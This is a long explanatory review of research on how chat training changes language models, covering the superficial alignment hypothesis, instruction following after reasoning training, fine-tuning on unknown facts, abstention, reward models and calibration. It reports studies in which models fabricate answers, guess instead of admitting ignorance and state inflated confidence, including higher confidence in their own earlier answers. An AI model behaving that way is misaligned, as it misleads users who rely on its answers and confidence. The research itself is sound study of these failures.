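Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part. A language model's last layer turns the network's internal summary of the text into a score for every possible next token. The team trained only this layer of a Llama 2 base model, keeping the others frozen, to match Llama 2 Chat's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. Because the new layer can change which token the model picks but not how the earlier layers process the text, they call whatever it can copy from the chat model superficial.

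These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, and of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA:

| Test and model size | Base | Base with new last layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

Across both sizes combined, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in arithmetic and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the improvement on tests of toxic and harmful replies.

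One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, bought by the dozen. The base model added up the prices per dozen, ignored the quantities, and got $203. With the new last layer, it worked step by step and correctly found the three costs, $204, $160 and $330, but then gave their sum as $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, $694. A comparison like Lin's would count the difference between $894 and $694 as only one token, even though it makes the answer wrong.

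The remaining gap shows that post-training did more than the last layer could copy, but Llama 2 Chat had both SFT and RLHF, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a last layer can pick up. On a newer base model, they found that retraining the last layer added more information than other light methods did and gave lower accuracy. A change that the last layer can't copy might therefore still be small.

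Evidence from inside the network partly supports the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped the internal states for a passage of text between base and post-trained versions of a model. Swapping them from the middle of the network onward didn't change the model's judgment. Post-training seems to have acted mainly at the positions after the passage, where the model produces its answer. In some models, though, less information was available at the answer position after post-training, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

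### Base models trained on chat data

GPT-3 was a base model in a stricter sense than many current ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, lists the data used in midtraining, a stage of about 100 billion tokens after the base model's main pretraining. About 1.1% was the Tülu 3 demonstration data, 5% was the FLAN instruction collection, and roughly 8% was step-by-step reasoning, much of it from other models. The developers included this material to prepare the model for post-training. The Tülu portion alone is about 1,500 times the size of LIMA's training set. If such a model follows instructions after a small adjustment, that is weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary web text.

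Cleaner base models are hard to find. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean, but can't rule out that newer base models such as Llama were trained on other models' outputs. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data. Training on answers alone worked equally well there, raising the win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%. Deliberately added instruction data therefore can't explain their result, although the model's training data may have included some chat transcripts from the web.

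Some chat behaviour still comes clearly from post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where models get their stock statements about whether they are conscious. The standard denial was common in the SFT demonstrations but almost absent from the pretraining text, even for OLMo 2, whose pretraining data included assistant transcripts. SFT made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, and DPO then suppressed claims to be conscious. Without the special markers that frame a chat, the models largely behaved like base models again. The models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the result fits the idea that post-training attaches a way of replying to a format.

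### Reasoning training and explicit constraints

Many recent chat models also learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that the differing words were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "perhaps". As the answer went on, disagreement with ordinary models fell to about 20% of positions but then rose to about 30%. The ordinary models were much smaller, but a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so size is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

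This training can make a model worse at doing what it is told. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, took 420 problems from existing mathematics tests and added to each one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B in several ways and measured how often it met every constraint in a prompt:

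| Training | All constraints met (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then RL with verifiable rewards | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| RL with verifiable rewards only | 10.48 | 28.39 |

After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy more than doubled, but the number of prompts on which it followed instructions fell by half, from about 67 to 32. It was already poor at following instructions before this training. Nearly all of the drop came from SFT on another model's long reasoning, and the reinforcement learning that followed made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning alone caused a smaller drop.

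Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the final answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, a larger model, Qwen3 32B, met all constraints 59.29% of the time, up from 43.81%. Evidently the model could follow many of the instructions it had previously failed to follow, although its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 63.81%.

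Developers can also train a model directly to follow instructions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that trains the model to meet constraints a program can check. In tests run immediately before and after it, the stage raised the model's score from 90.5% to 94.5% on IFEval, a standard test of such constraints, and from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench, a harder one.

### Reliability or new ability

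The clearest advantage of chat models over prompted base models is reliability. Zhao and colleagues tried the URIAL prompt on the base version of GPT-4, using a test with a question and a follow-up. On the first question, the base model scored 7.96, not far below the GPT-4 chat model's 8.96. On the follow-up, the base model scored 5.04 and the chat model 9.03. The prompt contained no follow-up questions, which explains part of the gap. Adding some to the prompt raised the follow-up score of base Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, but the official chat version scored 7.73. Base models were also sensitive to how randomly the software sampled tokens, while the chat version they tested did about equally well at every setting.

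Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information a model needs to reach a given score by looking for the shortest program, including any prompt, data or extra weights, that gets it there. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score, 68.5%. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score. With SmolLM3, a smaller model, post-training also raised the team's best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%, so it did more than make existing ability easier to reach. Some of that gain may come from practice, since both models' post-training included the training data for this test.

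Most of this evidence concerns post-training as a whole. Comparing InstructGPT with its SFT version gives a better estimate of what RLHF itself adds, but it measures how much people liked the answers rather than what the model could do. On the present evidence, RLHF makes a model more dependable at what it could already do. The arithmetic that Chen's last layer couldn't reproduce may well be a new ability, but the model could have learned it from demonstrations as easily as from human feedback.

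## Training on answers the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers written by people who know things the model doesn't. According to a well-known argument, this teaches the model to make things up, and reinforcement learning is needed to correct it. AI researcher Leo Gao published a version of this argument in 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a talk in April 2023, and Goldberg restated it in the essay whose readers argued over InstructGPT's bar chart. That chart covered only tasks that came with a text, whereas the argument is about questions a model must answer from memory.

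### How imitation could teach guessing

Gao's version applies to any system trained by imitation. Suppose a person who knows some fact h writes an answer x that depends on it. The model sees the question but not h, so the closest it can come to imitating the person is to match the average over all the values that h might have:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h).

Sampling from this distribution means picking a value of h at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and then writing what a person who knew that value would write. The person sounded confident because she knew the fact, but the imitation sounds just as confident about a fact picked at random, and readers can't tell the difference from the text. When the model has information the person lacked, imitating her makes it leave that information out.

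In the talk, Schulman used two questions about films, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The first is what genre *Star Wars* belongs to. The answer appears many times in the pretraining text, so a demonstration with the answer "sci-fi" only teaches the model to give answers it has already learned. The second is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called. If the title, *Solo*, was not in the pretraining text, the same kind of demonstration teaches the model to answer questions whose answers it has not learned.

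To see why, suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.5 on the second question and spreads the rest evenly over 50 plausible titles. *Solo* then gets 0.01, and the loss is 4.61. Training can lower the loss by storing this one title. It can also move all the probability from "I don't know" to the titles, which doubles *Solo* to 0.02 and cuts the loss to 3.91. The second change teaches the model nothing about films, but it lowers the loss on every training question whose answer the model lacks, so it is the one that generalises. When asked about another obscure film, the model will now name a title and be wrong 98% of the time.

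Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead. For example, a right answer might score 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the model is right about *Star Wars* 90% of the time, answering scores 0.8 on average, while guessing at the Solo film scores −0.96. The best policy is therefore to answer the first question and decline the second, and the scoring doesn't require a record of which facts the model knows. Goldberg concludes from this that developers "must use RL" for questions of this kind.

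### What has to be true for this to work

To learn to decline only when it should, a model needs a usable signal of whether it knows the answer. Schulman thought models have such a signal, at least for simple questions. He proposed first using demonstrations to get the model to express doubt or reject a premise at all, so that there is something to reward, and then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

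The scorer also has to catch wrong answers, which is hard. In an earlier interview on the podcast Talk RL, Schulman described WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited its sources. Its raters often knew nothing about the topics they were judging, and he thought their work would have been very hard without the citations. He worried less about random disagreement among raters than about consistent biases, such as a liking for long answers. In the 2023 talk he added that a reward model trained on rankings learns which answer people prefer but gets no good signal of how much better it is, so it may penalize a fabricated detail about as much as a clumsy phrase.

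Gao saw another problem in the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RLHF. The penalty is as large for a change that corrects overconfidence as for any other change of the same size, so it also limits the correction.

Several readers of Goldberg's essay doubted the first half of the argument too. They asked why, if training updates all the weights, the model wouldn't learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining.

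### New facts are slow to learn

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put that to the test. They took questions with one short answer, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and first measured which answers PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, already knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. With each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, 170 answers in all, and sorted the questions into four classes:

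- Highly known: every greedy answer was right (24% of questions).
- Maybe known: some greedy answers were right (23%).
- Weakly known: no greedy answer was right, but some sampled ones were (17%).
- Unknown: no answer was right (36%).

They then fine-tuned the model for up to 50 passes through 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of questions whose answers the model did not know. The test questions covered other people and places, so the model could not learn their answers from the training set.

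The model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. After it, accuracy fell as the model learned more of them. A straight line fits the relation well:

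accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. A model that has learned an all-known set should score about 44%, and one that has learned an all-unknown set about 29%. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were absent from training, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0.

Training on a single class at a time shows what was lost. These are the percentages of right answers at the best stopping point and after all 50 passes:

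| Training examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers about nearly half of the facts it had known best. The best training set consisted of facts the model could only sometimes recall, rather than the facts it knew best. Training on these examples taught it to retrieve such facts more reliably, which complicates the idea that fine-tuning teaches only a format.

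Most developers would use far fewer than fifty passes, but the harm also occurs with less extreme amounts of training. The InstructGPT SFT model that judges compared with the others was trained for 16 passes over its demonstrations.

### Forgetting is not the same as guessing

The experiment supports the practical warning better than the explanation. Schulman and Goldberg predicted that a model would invent answers to questions it can't answer, but Gekhman and colleagues measured wrong answers to questions the model could answer before. In their main experiment the models always answered, so it could not show whether they became more reluctant to admit ignorance.

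*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares one researcher with the first study, points to a different cause. The researchers first reproduced the earlier result on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't peculiar to PaLM. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data held only known facts.

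The team then taught the model made-up places and their countries. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. Names that were part code and part city had an effect between these two.

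Kaplan and colleagues propose that the harm occurs because facts share storage. If it came from a habit of answering without knowledge, they reason, the codes should have done as much damage as the names. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the network's internal representations of the two names are. Penalizing drift in the model's output probabilities, much as RLHF does, cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves didn't work.

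This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models learn a habit of guessing, because the model could already locate Milan without guessing. A model could lose Milan's location through interference and, separately, learn to invent locations for towns that never appeared in its training data.

### What a model says when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied that second behaviour directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. As in the invented film example, a model that can't work out the answers to a group of training questions can still lower its total loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them, the single distribution of answers that does best on average. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

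The first test of this used multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The resulting models both did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

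With trivia questions they made three versions of the training data:

- Every question had its correct answer. The model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer. The model increasingly wrote "I don't know" instead of inventing something.
- The same number of "I don't know" answers went to questions picked at random. The model then abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

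The difference between the last two versions shows that the model had a usable signal of what it did not know, and that training could link a response to that signal. SFT can therefore teach a model when to abstain, provided someone has first found out what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues found much the same when they took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the share of all test questions answered wrongly fell from 57% to about 22%, and the share answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

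Developers can estimate what a model knows by asking it many times. Goldberg assumed they couldn't tell, so his "must" is too strong. Making this estimate took more than 15 million model runs for Gekhman's short questions, and it is harder for long answers that mix known and unknown facts. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it can avoid much of this work.

### The reward model can have the same fault

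Kang and colleagues also trained models with PPO, which discouraged fabrication only when "I don't know" earned a higher reward than a wrong answer. A right answer always scored 2 and a wrong one −3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, since a guess might be right. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model abstained.

Those rewards came from the known correct answers. In RLHF, rewards come from a reward model, which is a language model with its own gaps in knowledge. The team trained reward models to tell right answers from wrong ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were right answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, true or false. When they were all wrong answers, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

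A reward model that overrates claims it can't check will train a chat model to make more of them. To measure this effect in longer text, Kang and colleagues trained two reward models for biographies and for plots of films and books. Both learned from the scores of an automatic fact-checker, which gave 2 for each true statement and −3 for each false one. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which include facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't learned. The "conservative" one was trained on answers by Llama 2 7B, the same model it was built on. Llama 2 7B is usually wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so this reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

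Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated the quality of answers on unfamiliar subjects. The language models trained with each made about the same number of true statements, but the one trained with the conservative reward made far fewer false ones. It also made fewer false statements than the plain SFT model and at least as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the SFT model described a small, yellow, furry dog and his owner Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward wrote only that it was "a series of short films featuring puppets."

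This is the best support for the claim that scoring a model's own attempts can work better than imitation, but it depends on a condition that ordinary RLHF may not meet. If a developer trains a reward model on human ratings of excellent, well-informed answers, the reward model may learn to give high scores to claims it can't verify.

### Ordinary instruction data

Trivia questions are very different from the data that developers use. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data, about 3,500 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection. They split each answer into separate claims and questioned Qwen3 4B Base about each one. By their test, the model knew 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge, so standard SFT would have trained it to assert the other claims, roughly a fifth, without knowing them.

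They then rewrote the answers so that all, half or none of these claims were known, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals (302) the same. Each trained model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training (%) | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
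| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one that was never trained to assert claims it didn't know learned to refuse often. This looks like the guessing habit that the argument predicts, and interference between similar facts doesn't obviously explain it. This more cautious model improved, but it also made far fewer true statements. The answers in the three training sets differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, which could account for part of the difference between the models.

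### Copying a stronger model

Schulman and Goldberg both warned about distillation, a cheap way to build a chat model by training a base model on the answers of a stronger one. Alpaca was the best-known example in 2023. Like a knowledgeable demonstrator, the stronger model gives answers that the base model doesn't know, so the base model learns to state facts it doesn't have. Goldberg added that the base model may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but the stronger model couldn't.

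Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on factual questions outside the training data first rose from 82.0% to about 87%, then fell to 79.5%. This modest net loss of 2.5 points measures forgetting rather than fabrication. *Distillation Traps and Guards* examined questions that student models got right before distillation and wrong after it. It attributed many of the failures on factual questions to overconfidence passed on by the teacher model. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found higher fabrication rates on three tests in models trained on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, but that training changed the style of the answers as well as their factual content.

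Becker and colleagues found no improvement from training a model on its own answers, which can't contain knowledge it lacks. After this training, 34.0% of its biographical claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after standard SFT. A base model's own answers already contain fabrications, and the training reinforces them.

### Whether later training repairs the damage

None of these experiments tests RLHF with human raters at the scale of a commercial chat model. Kang's reinforcement learning used small models, narrow tasks and an automatic fact-checker. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also compares reinforcement learning with SFT directly. In one setting, reinforcement learning reduced fabrication more than three times as much as SFT did, but the SFT run used much less data because making more was too expensive.

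Researchers can test each training stage in two families of open models, and the results seem to disagree. Becker and colleagues ran their biography test on OLMo 3 7B. After SFT, the model refused 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. Those figures rose to 200 and 45.7% after DPO, and to 229 and 51.8% after RL with verifiable rewards. On a second set of subjects, about half of whom had no Wikipedia page, the supported share hardly changed. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), by contrast, the rate of confident errors in the Tülu 3 models rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after SFT and 2.79% after DPO.

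Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement. The Tülu answers were about three tokens long, which leaves little room to express doubt, whereas OLMo could refuse to write a biography at all. The preference data may also matter, because DPO trains on supplied answers that need not be the model's own. Gekhman and colleagues note that such answers can contain facts new to the model, in which case DPO could repeat the problem that reinforcement learning was supposed to solve.

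## Confidence before and after chat training

The harm from a fabricated answer depends partly on how sure the model appears to be. If a model gave a reliable probability that each answer was right, users could check the doubtful answers and rely on the rest. Base models often have such probabilities, but post-training usually makes them less reliable, even when it improves the answers.

### Measuring calibration

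A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

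ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 65% confidence and gets 39 of them (65%) right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It gives the other 40 with 95% confidence and gets 30 (75%) right, so the gap is 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

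A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are uninformative. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

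Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They read the probability the model assigns to the answer's token, ask the model to state how confident it is, or sample many answers and count how many agree. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. OpenAI measured the model's confidence on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The base model was "highly calibrated", but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

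The base and chat versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the chat version did much better on TruthfulQA. Post-training therefore made GPT-4 repeat fewer misconceptions, but it also made the model's probabilities a poorer guide to when it was wrong. The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Why a calibrated base model still fabricates

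Calibration follows from the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its first choice on a group of two-option questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673 without any new knowledge, so training tends to make that correction.

But calibration describes the model's probabilities, and a user sees only an answer sampled from them. If a person's birthday doesn't appear in the training data and can't be inferred from it, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 99.7% of the time, and the sentence will look just like one that states a real birthday.

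Kalai and Vempala worked out how often a calibrated base model should fabricate facts. They used a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the share of facts missing from a training set from those that appear exactly once. If 20 of every 100 birthday statements in the data concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20 of the next 100 will concern someone whose birthday is not in the data. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, if people come up as often as they do in the training text.

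Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, E is the number of wrong answers available for each question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364, so with 100 million statements and s at 20%, the two middle terms are 0.5% and 1.5%, and the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. The bound is nearly tight, since a calibrated method exists whose error rate is barely above s.

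Kalai and colleagues proved a more general theorem in the same paper, which covers errors of every kind. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability exceeds a cut-off, and an error otherwise. Under the theorem, the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. For the birthdays of people missing from the data, the classifier can do no better than chance, an error rate of 50%, so the model will get nearly all of them wrong.

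These proofs assume training data with no false statements, and real data would make fabrication worse. But they don't show that all fabrication is unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to fabricate the kinds of facts that appear repeatedly in the data, such as the titles of published papers. When models make these errors, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

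Because of the term δ, post-training can reduce fabrication by giving up calibration. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of the proof, because it doesn't produce facts as often as the training text does. In practice, post-training often fails to reduce fabrication. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Kalai and colleagues blame exam-style grading, which rewards guessing.

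The proof is about how often a model produces facts of a given probability, while OpenAI measured GPT-4's confidence in four listed options. A model could learn to abstain on unknown birthdays and still give accurate probabilities to A, B, C and D, so GPT-4's loss of calibration was not necessarily a side effect of fabricating less.

### Six models with and without the chat format

Chat models normally receive text in a chat format with special markers, and base models don't, so comparing them can mix the effect of training with the effect of the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects by testing six chat models on MMLU with and without the format. It measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

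| Model | Accuracy (%), base | Accuracy (%), chat with format | ECE, base | ECE, chat without format | ECE, chat with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
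| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every chat model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. On average, training raised the ECE by 0.131 and the format added another 0.027, so training accounts for more than four fifths of the increase. The effect varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B lost little calibration, while the chat version of Gemma 3 4B was about as overconfident as a model can be. Its ECE was almost exactly 0.419, the value for a model that puts 100% on every answer it chooses and is right 58.1% of the time.

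Like the GPT-4 result, the table reflects post-training as a whole. A single prompt can also give a poor estimate of a model's uncertainty. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that rewording a question without changing its meaning can considerably shift the distribution of a model's answers, and that combining samples from several wordings gives a better estimate. Still, the wording of a prompt is unlikely to explain why all six pairs changed in the same direction.

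The chat format also affects a chat model's measured confidence in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

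Confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own than when it came from the user, by an average of 16, 18 and 27 percentage points for the three methods. Most of these answers were wrong, since the team tried all four options for every question. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, stating percentages 11 points higher for answers presented as its own, but the difference for Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points.

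Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer. Flattery of users can't explain the effect, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers instead. Whatever the cause, a simple remedy is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right.

### Which stages preserve calibration

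To find out which kind of training worsens calibration, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and then DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was much worse. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of DPO, but it doesn't test RLHF itself.

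The team measured confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than in one token. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Many chat models were overconfident. For base models that answered directly, calibration had no clear relation to accuracy, so a weak model's confidence can predict its error rate about as well as a strong model's.

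Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between the stages to the loss. SFT keeps the next-token loss, which pushes the model towards calibration. DPO and reinforcement learning drop that loss, and their new objectives don't push the model towards calibration. The team proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels would lower the loss, but their explanation also depends on a conjecture that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments.

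The explanation also predicts that base models should sometimes be poorly calibrated. To adjust its confidence in an answer, a model has to estimate roughly how likely it is to give that answer before it writes the first word. It can plausibly do this for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation. Base models did become badly underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. The most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. For instance, if 30 of 50 samples agree on the right answer, the measured confidence is only 60%.

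The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on could do this. So a model can lose calibration simply by reasoning before it answers, without any reward or human preference. Chat models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set of problems.

### Rewards for the single best answer

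Rewarding right answers can push a model away from calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 questions, and answer A is right on 80 of them and answer B on the other 20. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8. But if a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the model does better by always answering A, which is right on 80% of the questions, than by answering A 80% of the time, which is right on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

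According to the formula for RLHF's ideal result, training multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(0.6/β), because the average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With β at 0.5, A's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.93, and with β at 0.1 it rises to 0.9994. A rise to 0.9994 would greatly increase the pretraining loss, because B is still right on a fifth of the questions.

One can object that this is not a fault. Someone who thinks "yes" is 80% likely to be right will say "yes" every time, and a user would prefer that to a random "no" one time in five. On this view, the probability that a chat model says "yes" is no longer its estimate that "yes" is true, and it is a mistake to treat it as one in a calibration plot.

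The objection is correct about what such plots measure, and some evidence suggests that the underlying estimate survives chat training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open chat models on seven tasks. The models' average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26. Confidence values tended to be near 0 or 1. One exception was GLM-4 9B, which had an ECE below 0.09 on all four classification tasks, so a finished chat model need not be badly calibrated.

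But if the objection were the full explanation, a chat model should give the 80% when asked for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in three ways, and every chat model was worse calibrated than its base model in all three. For stated percentages, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.173 to 0.414. Base models also did poorly at stating percentages. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.521 before any chat training. Base models' calibration is mainly in their token probabilities and the spread of their answers, and they can't reliably state their confidence in words.

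### Reward models that favour confident wording

Training on preferences could also teach overconfidence directly, if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of existing answers. They gave the reward model ArmoRM pairs of identical answers, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and one with a score from 0 to 3. For good answers, ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher 2,884 times and the unconfident copy higher 89 times. For bad answers, where low confidence would be more accurate, it still scored the confident copy higher 2,598 times and the unconfident copy higher 374 times.

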